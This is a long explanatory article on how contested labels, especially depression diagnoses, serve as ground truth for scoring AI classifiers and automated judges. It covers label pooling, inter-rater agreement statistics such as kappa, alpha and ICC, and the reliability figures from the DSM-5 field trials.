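# What counts as a correct AI judgment when the target labels are contested

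## What a label stands for and how it becomes the test of an AI

In machine learning, a label is the category or score that a person or a procedure assigns to one item, such as "depressed" for a recorded interview or "toxic" for an online comment. Developers train AI systems on labels and then test the systems against them. They usually call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase to remote sensing, where since the 1960s it has meant a direct measurement at ground level rather than an interpretation of data from far away.

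That older meaning suits things that someone can go and measure. Depression, toxicity and helpfulness are constructs, which are attributes that nobody can observe directly. Raters, the people who assign the labels, have to infer them from signs. Competent and careful raters often disagree about such a label because they understand or define the construct differently. The label is then contested, but the AI system's score still depends on matching it.

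### How an AI is scored against labels

The relevant systems are classifiers, which assign items to categories, and automated judges, which are language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems in place of human raters.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to test an automated judge. Evaluators assemble a set of items, each with one output from an AI system, instructions for rating it and a list of permitted answers, such as Yes and No. Several people rate each item, and the evaluators combine their ratings into one pooled label, which many researchers call the gold label. The judge then rates the same items, and its score is the share of its answers that match the pooled labels.

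Testing a classifier follows the same steps, though the label may come from a questionnaire instead of a panel. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) describes classifiers for detecting depression in English and Mandarin speech. A speaker is labeled "depressed" if their total on a standard questionnaire was 10 or more. The English test set has 23 people, six of them with that label. A program that labeled everyone healthy would match 17 of the 23 labels, or 74%. If one person's total moved from 9 to 10, a system's score would shift by more than four percentage points.

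When several people rate an item, someone has to choose how to combine their answers. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of crowdsourced ratings, gives formulas for two common rules, the average and the majority vote. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average is the share of raters who said yes. The majority vote is 1 if that share exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Six yeses out of ten therefore become 0.6 under the average and 1 under the majority vote. Researchers call a single category a hard label and a probability over categories a soft label, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) explains.

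*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a protocol that pools the labels of eleven language models by majority vote. It uses majority voting because the method is easy to interpret, needs no training data, and beat more complex methods in earlier studies with ten to twenty fairly good raters. The protocol breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the labels, which is harmless when ties are rare and the labels are uncontroversial.

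The whole procedure assumes that each item has one correct label and that the pooled label is it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the first half of this down in a form that survey researchers and psychologists have long used:

Y = μ + ε

Here Y is the label that one rater gives an item on one occasion, μ is the item's true label and ε is the error. Chew and colleagues divide the error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the rater, and slips caused by tiredness or distraction. Pooling labels from several raters works well against slips, since ten people seldom slip in the same direction on the same item. It does little about mistakes that everybody makes because the item is misleading, or that come from a tendency all the raters share. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) describe raters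 who judge "student engagement" only by raised hands. Such raters can agree almost perfectly and all miss the students who are engaged but quiet.

An item may also have no single true label. Guerdan and colleagues point out that whether a comment is toxic may depend on its cultural context, and that raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful. To allow for this, Chew and colleagues offer a second version of their model, in which an item's true label may differ from rater to rater. Under the usual scoring, a judge loses a point for a defensible answer whenever most raters preferred another.

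Even the list of categories affects the score. Högberg and colleagues report that investigators trained a classifier to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. The investigators then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, trained a new classifier and got 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on the use. Planners choosing a landing site for a rover might need a distinction that is lost with only five classes.

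### Four levels between a word and a number

Social scientists have spent decades measuring concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as ideology and democracy. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating AI systems poses the same kind of problem. They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier (2001) that separates four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instrument and the measurement.

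The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. For "depression", these include a bad week, grief after a death, a lifelong gloomy temperament and an illness that psychiatrists treat. These meanings overlap, and some conflict.

A systematized concept is one explicit definition out of that spread. The best-known one for depression is in the DSM, the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, which is the American Psychiatric Association's list of diagnoses and their criteria. Von Mücke-Heim, Urbina-Treviño and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing a depression-like syndrome for translational neuropsychiatry*, summarise the fifth edition, DSM-5. A depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms, nearly all the time, for at least two weeks:

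- depressed mood
- diminished interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- too little or too much sleep
- agitation or slowing of movement
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or inappropriate guilt
- poor concentration or indecision
- thoughts of death or suicide

One of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or diminished interest, and neither a substance nor another medical condition should explain the symptoms better. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, has a similar definition that adds a tenth symptom, hopelessness.

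The measurement instrument is the procedure that turns the definition into a result, such as a questionnaire, an interview script, a set of guidelines for raters, or a rule for pooling. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) describes one common instrument, the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks how often each of eight symptoms has bothered a person in the past two weeks. The symptoms are roughly the DSM's list without suicidal thoughts. Each answer earns 0 to 3 points, for a total between 0 and 24, and the usual cutoff is 10. The measurement is one person's result, such as a total of 12 and therefore the label "depressed".

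A person can be labelled depressed from a questionnaire score without meeting the clinical definition. Suppose a man sleeps badly, feels tired, has no appetite and cannot concentrate nearly every day, and reports no other symptoms. He scores 12 on the PHQ-8 and counts as depressed in a dataset that uses the cutoff. His answers do not meet the DSM-5 definition, which requires at least five symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. A classifier that matched his label would have correctly predicted that his score reached the cutoff, but this would not show that it could recognise a depressive episode.

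Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a general definition of a stereotype and leave crowdworkers to fill in the rest. Workers may disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Researchers can't look up the right answers, because abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. They need other evidence about validity, and theorists dispute what it should consist of.

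### Disputes about the definition and about its application

Separating the levels lets us ask what a disagreement is about. Wallach and colleagues distinguish conceptual debates, about whether the systematized concept captures what people mean by the word, from operational debates, in which people accept the definition but dispute whether an instrument picks out the cases that fall under it.

When grief should count as depression has long been debated. DSM-IV's "bereavement exclusion" set a higher bar for diagnosing depression in someone who had recently lost a loved one. DSM-5 dropped the exclusion, but ICD-11 still sets a higher bar, requiring that the depressive state last at least a month and include some symptoms that are unlikely in normal grief, such as severe guilt unconnected with the person who died. Suppose a widow has had five symptoms of depression for the three weeks since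 her husband's death. Even if two clinicians agree on every fact about her, one who follows DSM-5 may diagnose depression, while one who follows ICD-11 may not do so yet.

Reading her interview more carefully would not end that dispute, but other evidence is relevant. In *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, Mario Maj cites follow-up studies in which people whose depression had followed a bereavement were no more likely to have later episodes than people with no history of depression. He takes this as support for the ICD-11 rule. Maj chaired the ICD-11 working group on mood disorders, so he is a party to the debate, but this is the right kind of argument for deciding where a category should end.

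In a dispute about how to apply a definition, the definition stays the same but the instruments differ. Maske, Busch and colleagues (2015), in *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, compared two instruments on 4,282 adults in Germany. They used the PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 plus a question on suicidal thoughts, scored here by counting symptoms instead of adding up points, and the CIDI, a scripted diagnostic interview. Both derive from the DSM-IV criteria, and both were meant to identify people who had the depressive syndrome in the past two weeks. The PHQ-9 identified 2.7% of people as cases and the CIDI 3.9%, but only 1.5% were cases on both, which is fewer than a third of those who were cases on at least one.

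The two instruments' labels still matched for about 96% of people, because both classed 94.8% of the sample as not depressed. A high match rate can therefore hide deep disagreement about who has the condition, which is one reason researchers also use agreement coefficients that correct for chance.

Maske and colleagues attribute part of the gap to wording. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms present on more than half the days, but not whether they lasted most of the day. The CIDI question about recent symptoms could include people who had largely recovered. The CIDI also counted tiredness as a main symptom, which follows the older ICD-10 rather than the DSM, so the instrument itself included part of a rival definition. The distinction between the two kinds of dispute is therefore useful but not always clear.

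Longer interviews do not remove the problem. Levis, McMillan and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability*, pooled 46 datasets on 12,759 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. At the same level of symptoms, the odds of a diagnosis were 3.7 times as high with a brief interview called the MINI as with the CIDI, another interview that researchers typically treat as equivalent. That estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval 1.2 to 11.4) because only three of the studies used the CIDI and each study used a single interview. But an earlier analysis of 57 other studies also found that the MINI gave the diagnosis about twice as often, and its designers intended it to be overinclusive.

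### Five ways a label can be unstable

A label may fail to hold steady from one rater, or one year, to the next for several reasons:

- Rater error: the rater gives a label that the rater's own definition and the available facts do not support.
- Missing information: the item lacks a fact that would settle the label.
- A vague boundary: the raters share a definition and the facts, but the case lies where the definition draws no clear line.
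- Rival definitions: the raters apply different definitions to the same facts.
- Revision over time: the category itself changes, so that a label that was right under one edition is wrong under the next.

A finished dataset rarely records which of these was at work. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset, with labels drawn from a field guide, that puts every species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. That was a sensible precaution for people who planned to eat the mushrooms. But the dataset does not record which species were unknown, so its users cannot distinguish them from species known to be poisonous.

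Cutoffs can conceal a vague boundary in a similar way. Patten (2023), in *Problematic features of episode-based definitions of depression*, notes that PHQ-9 scores show no break in their distribution around the cutoff of 10. The cutoff still puts scores of 9 and 10 in different categories and scores of 10 and 27 in the same one. The two-week rule likewise separates an episode of 13 days from one of 14.

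The DSM's categories are under review. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) presents proposals for a new structure that would add biological factors, living conditions and symptoms that occur across diagnoses. Clinicians' current labels may need translating before anyone can compare them with labels from the next edition.

### Ten clinicians and one interview

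One invented case can be used to compare standards of correctness. Ten clinicians read the same interview with one patient and judge whether the patient has major depressive disorder, the DSM diagnosis for people who have had depressive episodes and no history of mania. Six say yes and four say no. From the same interview, classifier A gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.95, and classifier B gives it 0.60.

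Classifiers A and B are equally good under the usual scoring, because the majority vote is yes and both give yes a probability above 0.5. If the evaluators compare the probabilities instead, which classifier is better depends on how they pool the labels. A is closer to a majority label of 1, with an error of 0.05 against B's 0.40, but B exactly matches an average label of 0.6, while A is off by 0.35.

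It is also unclear what the two numbers are probabilities of. B's 0.60 might be the chance that this patient has the disorder, or the chance that a clinician picked at random would diagnose it. If A's number has the first meaning and B's has the second, the two numbers do not conflict.

The six-to-four count doesn't show why the answers split. The four who said no may have overlooked an answer about sleep. The interview may never have established how long the symptoms lasted, or the patient may have described a low mood that came and went for about two weeks. Perhaps the patient is recently bereaved and the four apply the stricter ICD-11 rule, or still diagnose as they learned to under DSM-IV. In each case the evaluators would have the same ten answers and the same two probabilities, and could not tell from these alone which classifier is right.

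## How agreement between raters is measured

The ten clinicians who split six to four over one interview form 45 pairs. In 21 of those pairs both clinicians gave the same answer, so their percent agreement is 47%. Researchers usually compute this figure over many items. Percent agreement is the simplest measure of reliability, the degree to which independent ratings of the same items agree. The other common measures are kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. They differ in how they account for agreement by chance and in whether they count small disagreements less than large ones.

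### What each measure counts as disagreement

Percent agreement counts every mismatch equally, so two raters who call a case of depression "mild" and "moderate" lower the score as much as two who call it "mild" and "severe". Percent agreement also includes matches that guessing would produce.

Kappa, in Cohen's original version for two raters, removes that credit:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Pe is calculated from how often each rater uses each category. If two raters each say yes to half the items, they would be expected to agree on half of them even if they never looked at the items (0.5 × 0.5 for yes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for no). Kappa is the agreement above chance (Po − Pe) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − Pe). It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement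 below chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. These basic forms count every disagreement equally.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if the ratings had nothing to do with the items. The researcher chooses how much weight to give each kind of mismatch. For unordered categories, every mismatch has a weight of 1. For scores on a scale with equal steps, the weight is the square of the gap, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, 12 items and values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories,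 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as scores with equal steps. Alpha is higher in the last two cases, even though the ratings are the same, because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical ratings. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each rating as a sum of the overall average, the item's distance from that average, the rater's own bias and leftover noise. The ICC for one rater is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

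ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise variance)

Suppose people rate the helpfulness of an AI system's answers. Differences between the answers contribute a variance of 9, differences in the raters' generosity contribute 3, and noise contributes 6. The ICC for absolute agreement is 9/18, or 0.5. The ICC for consistency leaves out the rater variance, so it is 9/15, or 0.6. Under the consistency version, a rater who always scores two points higher than a colleague agrees with that colleague perfectly. That is fine for ranking answers, but it would be a serious fault if raters were scoring patients and a fixed cutoff decided who counts as depressed.

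A low ICC can come from a lack of variety among the items as well as from careless raters, as Koo and Li (2016) point out in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. If the answers were nearly all alike, with a variance of 1 instead of 9, the same raters making the same errors would have an ICC of 0.1.

### How a rare category lowers kappa

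Kappa has a similar dependence on the items. Suppose two clinicians each assess the same 100 patients and agree on 90 of them. Of the other ten, the first clinician alone says yes to five and the second alone says yes to the other five. Kappa then depends on how many patients both of them diagnose:

| Both say yes | Both say no | Each clinician's rate of yes | Chance agreement (Pe) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
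| 45 | 45 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88 | 7% | 0.87 | 0.23 |

In the last row, two clinicians who each said yes to a random 7% of patients would agree 87% of the time, so 90% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) reports Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, even though raters did not make most of them by chance. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently, and it rises from 0.80 to 0.87 to 0.89 across the three rows as kappa falls.

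The two coefficients suit different purposes. In the last row, 12 patients received the diagnosis from at least one clinician, but the clinicians agreed on only two of them, so 0.23 is the better summary for anyone who wants to find the rare cases. AC1 is more useful for judging how often a second opinion would change a label. Researchers could serve both purposes by simply printing the table of counts.

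The effect is common in real data. In the German survey by Maske and colleagues, the questionnaire and the interview matched for about 96% of people, but kappa works out at about 0.4. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a sharper case from an AI benchmark. Three annotators gave each Danish test question one of two labels and were unanimous on 84% of the questions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, while AC1 was 0.88. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing the patterns of disagreement.

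### Why averaging raises reliability

Evaluators often score an AI against the mean of several ratings. As ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) explain in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, averaging k ratings leaves the item variance as it was and divides the variance from raters and noise by k. In the helpfulness example, three raters cut the unwanted variance from 9 to 3, so the ICC rises from 0.5 to 9/12, or 0.75. The ICC for one rater is enough to work this out:

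ICC of the mean of k raters = k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC)

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), three raters scored language models' answers to questions about recovery from back surgery. The ICC for accuracy rose from 0.25 for one rater to 0.50 for the mean of three, and the ICC for relevance rose from 0.15 to 0.35. By the formula, the mean of about 50 such raters would reach 0.90 for relevance.

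That 0.90 would not show that the mean measures relevance, because the item variance includes anything about an answer that shifts all the raters' scores in the same direction. If they all favour long answers, the effect of length counts as signal, and averaging reduces the noise but keeps that effect. The ICC also doesn't detect any leniency that the raters share, because, as Liljequist and colleagues show, adding the same constant to every rater's scores leaves it unchanged. Some raters may also take "relevant" to mean that an answer sticks to the question, and others that it covers what the patient needs to know. The mean of 50 raters is then a stable mix of the two meanings, in proportions that depend on whom the researchers recruited.

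### What noisy labels do to an AI's score

Suppose that every item has a true yes-or-no label and that each rater gets it wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A perfect classifier matches a rater whenever the rater is right, which is 80% of the time. It matches the majority vote of three raters whenever at least two of them are right:

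0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The human raters agree with each other on 68% of items. A perfect classifier would score 80% against one rater, about 90% against the majority of three, and 94% against the majority of five.

An imperfect classifier can pass 68% as well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general relation between an AI's true accuracy, θ, and the score it gets from imperfect human checkers:

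observed score = s·θ + a·(1 − θ)

Here s is the chance that a checker accepts a right answer, and a is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. For the raters above, s is 0.8 and a is 0.2. A classifier that is right 90% of the time then agrees with a single rater 74% of the time. In this example, any classifier more accurate than a single rater agrees with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other.

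Many researchers have treated human agreement as a ceiling on model performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this idea by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled items by the same probabilistic rule, so a close case could go either way. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at only 0.16. The model's agreement was higher because it always gave the likelier label, which the annotators sometimes didn't. When the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, the model settled between them and was closer to each than they were to each other.

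Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that had already scored higher than the agreement between their annotators. In their simulations, a model could fall short of that agreement when it lacked information that the annotators used. They suspect that older language systems usually lacked such information, which would explain why agreement looked like a ceiling on performance.

If the assumptions hold, researchers can estimate true accuracy from observed agreement. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, does this for a task with three categories. People agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. The model matched people 60.3% of the time, which implies that it was right about 69% of the time. The study also used the same assumptions to predict how often all three annotators would agree, and the prediction came close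 to the observed 59%. This is a fair test of whether errors are distributed as assumed, but it can't show that the raters' most common answer is correct, because the figures would be the same if most raters leaned towards the same wrong answer.

### Shared mistakes and rival definitions

Now suppose that the raters' errors are not independent. Three clinicians who trained together all miss depression in patients who complain only of pain and tiredness, and these missed cases make up 20% of the sample. The clinicians agree on every patient, so kappa is 1. A perfect classifier scores 80% against their majority vote, while a classifier that makes the same mistake as the clinicians scores 100%. Adding a hundred more raters who share that mistake would not change either score.

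Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed that rater errors can make a model's measured score too low or too high, depending on the kind of error. They simulated a dataset with known true labels, corrupted the labels as a human rater might, trained a neural network on the corrupted labels and scored it against both sets. When the errors were random, the network's measured score was too low, because some of its "mistakes" were errors in the test labels. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower values of kappa its measured score was too high. Where the true pattern in the data was weak, the score could be too high even with a kappa above 0.8.

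Most real cases lie between full independence and a completely shared mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, if γ is the correlation between their votes:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·γ)

When voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. On items where a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. The same arithmetic applies to panels of automated judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten language models, so even a unanimous verdict from the ten provided about as much evidence as three and a half independent judges would.

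The derivation also assumes that each item has one true label. Suppose two definitions of depression give opposite answers on every case in a batch of borderline cases. 80% of the available clinicians follow the first definition, 20% follow the second, and all of them apply their definition without error. If the evaluators draw clinicians at random for each case, two clinicians agree 68% of the time. A classifier that follows the first definition matches one clinician on 80% of cases and the majority of three on about 90%.

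These numbers are the same as before, so the formula would give each clinician a 20% error rate, even though each is right by their own definition. It would also count the more popular definition as the truth. To tell the two situations apart, the evaluators would have to track individual clinicians, because random errors are spread across everyone, while disagreements caused by a minority definition come repeatedly from the same people.

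Low agreement between raters can therefore mean different things for an AI evaluation. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items and agreed at a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading language models agreed with each other at 0.60. The study concludes that the human figure "caps everything", because nobody can validate a judge against a reference that doesn't exist. Yet the simulated annotators of Richie and colleagues agreed at almost the same level, 0.16, and a model still learned a good rule from them, because they shared a common rule beneath the noise. Nobody has shown that the astronomy annotators share such a rule, and the agreement between the two models doesn't show it either, because the models may make the same errors.

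### Reliability without validity

Unreliable labels also weaken correlations. If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose depression and later absence from work truly correlate at 0.6. If the depression ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the absence records 0.8, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.38.

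Even an AI system that predicts the true values perfectly can correlate with the labels only up to the square root of their reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this limit to ratings of how safe a street looks. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, which means two people's ratings would correlate at about 0.14. A perfect predictor could reach 0.37 against one person's ratings and about 0.75 against the averages the study used. The study's classifier reached 0.262, or 35% of the 0.75 limit, so noisy labels explain only part of its poor result.

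Researchers care about reliability because, by this formula, it limits how valid a rating can be. A rating with a reliability of 0.138 can't correlate strongly with the construct it is meant to measure. However, even a reliability of 1 doesn't guarantee any validity.

Thomas and colleagues describe raters of student engagement who look only for raised hands. Such raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose 18 of the 30 students in a class are engaged, but only six of the 18 raise their hands. Two raters label those six as engaged and the other 24 as not. Percent agreement is 100% and kappa and alpha are both 1, but the raters have missed two thirds of the engaged students. A classifier that detects raised hands scores 100% against their labels. One that correctly recognises all 18 engaged students scores 60%, because its labels differ from the raters' for the 12 engaged students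 who stayed quiet. More raters with the same instructions would not change any of these figures. Discovering the problem would require evidence from outside the ratings, such as what the quiet students had learned.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient by a published scale. On a well-known scale for kappa, cited by Thomas and colleagues, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". For the ICC, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. *A Reliable Method to Assess Keel Bone Fractures in Laying Hens* (2018) uses Cicchetti's scale instead, on which "poor" ends at 0.40 and "excellent" begins at 0.75. An ICC of 0.45 is therefore poor on Koo and Li's scale but fair on Cicchetti's. Koo and Li say that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and psychiatrists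 have disagreed about where to set the reliability cutoffs for their own diagnoses.

Reidsma and Carletta trace the popular threshold of 0.8 to a remark that Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He had noticed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when their reliability was below 0.8. In 1996 Carletta applied the rule to kappa in computational linguistics, where researchers mostly use labels to train classifiers. In 2008 she and Reidsma argued that no single threshold could work for that purpose.

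The same ratings can also fall into different bands of agreement, depending on whether the statistic describes a single rater or the mean of several. *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations* (2026) reports that when four reviewers scored medical guidelines, the ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer, which it labels substantial, and 0.91 for the mean of the four, labelled almost perfect. Both figures are correct, and the second is the relevant one if the researchers will use only the means. Some research teams discuss their disagreements until kappa reaches a threshold. Thomas and colleagues object that this can force a consensus and erase legitimate differences of interpretation from the data.

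How much reliability is enough depends on what the labels are for. If one clinician's label decides a patient's treatment, the reliability of a single rating matters, and a reliability figure for averaged ratings does not help that patient. Thomas and colleagues note that a teacher trainer who wants a few clear examples of good tutoring can use labels with a low kappa by keeping only the cases on which the raters agreed.

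## How far clinicians agree on psychiatric diagnoses

In 1970, psychiatrists in New York and London used the same diagnoses for different kinds of patient. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a study that compared hospital admissions in the two cities. New York hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia in many patients whom London hospitals would have diagnosed with manic-depressive illness. The first two editions of the DSM were little help, because they classified disorders by unproven psychological causes.

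Robert Spitzer led the work on DSM-III, published in 1980, which left causes aside and gave each disorder explicit criteria, such as a list of symptoms and rules for applying it. Psychiatrists with rival theories could then at least check the same list. The main purpose was to improve reliability. Every edition since has kept explicit criteria.

### The DSM-5 field trials

The American Psychiatric Association tested draft criteria for DSM-5 in 2010 and 2011 at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada, seven treating adults and four treating children. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. Two randomly chosen clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. Neither had met the patient before, and neither knew the patient's earlier diagnoses or the other clinician's conclusion.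 They interviewed as they normally would and then completed a computerised checklist of the criteria. They received about as much training as any clinician could get after the manual was published. Of the 2,246 patients who had a first interview, more than 86% returned for the second.

A simple random sample would have included too few people with the rarer disorders. For a disorder affecting 5% of patients, a precise estimate of kappa could require 560 patients at one centre. The organisers therefore sorted incoming patients into groups by their existing diagnoses or symptoms and sampled the rare groups more heavily. They weighted the results to match each clinic's real mix of patients. They did not exclude people with several disorders or unclear symptoms.

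Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report the results. These are some of the figures for adults:

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | 95% confidence interval | Kappa at individual centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
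| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | one centre only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | −0.04, 0.19 |

The last of these was a proposed diagnosis for people with milder symptoms of both anxiety and depression, and clinicians agreed on it no more often than chance would predict. Across adults and children, the trials produced usable estimates for 23 diagnoses. Fourteen had a kappa of at least 0.40, six were between 0.20 and 0.39, and three were below 0.20. Depression in children and adolescents also had a kappa of 0.28.

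The differences between centres matter as much as the pooled figures. Agreement on bipolar I disorder was 0.73 among clinicians at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 among those at the University of Texas at San Antonio. The confidence intervals do not overlap, and Regier and colleagues advise caution about the pooled figure of 0.56, which does not represent either centre. For depression, agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.42, but the intervals overlap slightly, so chance may account for part of the gap.

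San Antonio had the lowest kappa for all three of the diagnoses it tested successfully. Every site used the same criteria, so the difference probably came from the patients, the clinicians or the setting. The Mayo patients came from specialist mood and behavioural medicine programmes, whereas San Antonio's came from general psychiatry and veterans' services. Diagnoses collected from one hospital to train a classifier may therefore be less reliable than the pooled figure.

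### What a kappa of 0.28 means for a patient

The trials used a version of kappa that Clarke and colleagues explain as a difference in probabilities. It equals the probability that the second clinician makes the diagnosis when the first one did, minus the probability that the second makes it when the first did not.

Suppose that 30% of a clinic's patients receive a diagnosis of major depressive disorder. If the first clinician makes the diagnosis, the chance that the second confirms it is

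0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.496

If the first clinician does not make the diagnosis, the chance that the second does is

0.30 − 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.216

In a group of 1,000 such patients, the first clinician would diagnose 300. The second would confirm 149 of those diagnoses and diagnose another 151 patients whom the first had not. At least one clinician would diagnose 451 patients, but both would diagnose only a third of those. The two would still agree on about 70% of all the patients, mostly those whom neither diagnosed. For PTSD, with a kappa of 0.67 and the same 30% rate, the second clinician would confirm 77% of the first one's diagnoses.

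Having several clinicians assess each patient would make diagnoses more reliable. If five clinicians assessed a patient for depression, the share who diagnosed it would have a reliability of about 0.66 by the formula for averaged ratings, roughly that of a single clinician's diagnosis of PTSD. Few clinics could arrange five interviews for every patient, but this might be feasible for a small set of cases used to test an AI system.

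In ordinary care, clinicians also see most patients more than once. An editorial published with the results, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, notes that the trials required a diagnosis from one interview with little information from other people. The trials did not measure how much agreement improves when a clinician follows a patient over time. The figure of 0.28 therefore applies only to diagnoses made after a single interview, though the labels in many datasets are no better.

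### Why agreement on depression was so low

To explain why clinicians disagreed on major depressive disorder, Regier and colleagues point to patients with several disorders at once. Of the four disorders they looked at in the Houston centre's patients (PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety disorder), only a minority of patients had just one. New wording does not explain the disagreement, because the criteria for major depressive disorder had not changed since DSM-IV.

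Suppose one clinician finds that a veteran meets the criteria for all four diagnoses, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three, although they may have heard the same complaints. The kappas at Houston fit this pattern: 0.69 for PTSD, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and 0.25 for depression. A stronger test would compare agreement on patients with one disorder to agreement on patients with several.

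DSM-III handled many such cases by ranking the disorders, so that a higher one such as major depression took precedence over a lower one such as generalized anxiety disorder. Some of the agreement under DSM-III may therefore have come from this rule about which diagnosis to record. Later editions dropped much of the ranking because it hid useful information about patients.

Another reason, according to the editorial, is that the category is very broad, covering both gravely ill patients and many people who never seek treatment. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, and Helena Kraemer, the trials' chief methodologist, add that symptoms can fluctuate. In *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* (2012), they argue that the low figures reflect the difficulty clinicians face more accurately than the DSM-IV trials did, because those trials used carefully screened patients and specially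 trained clinicians.

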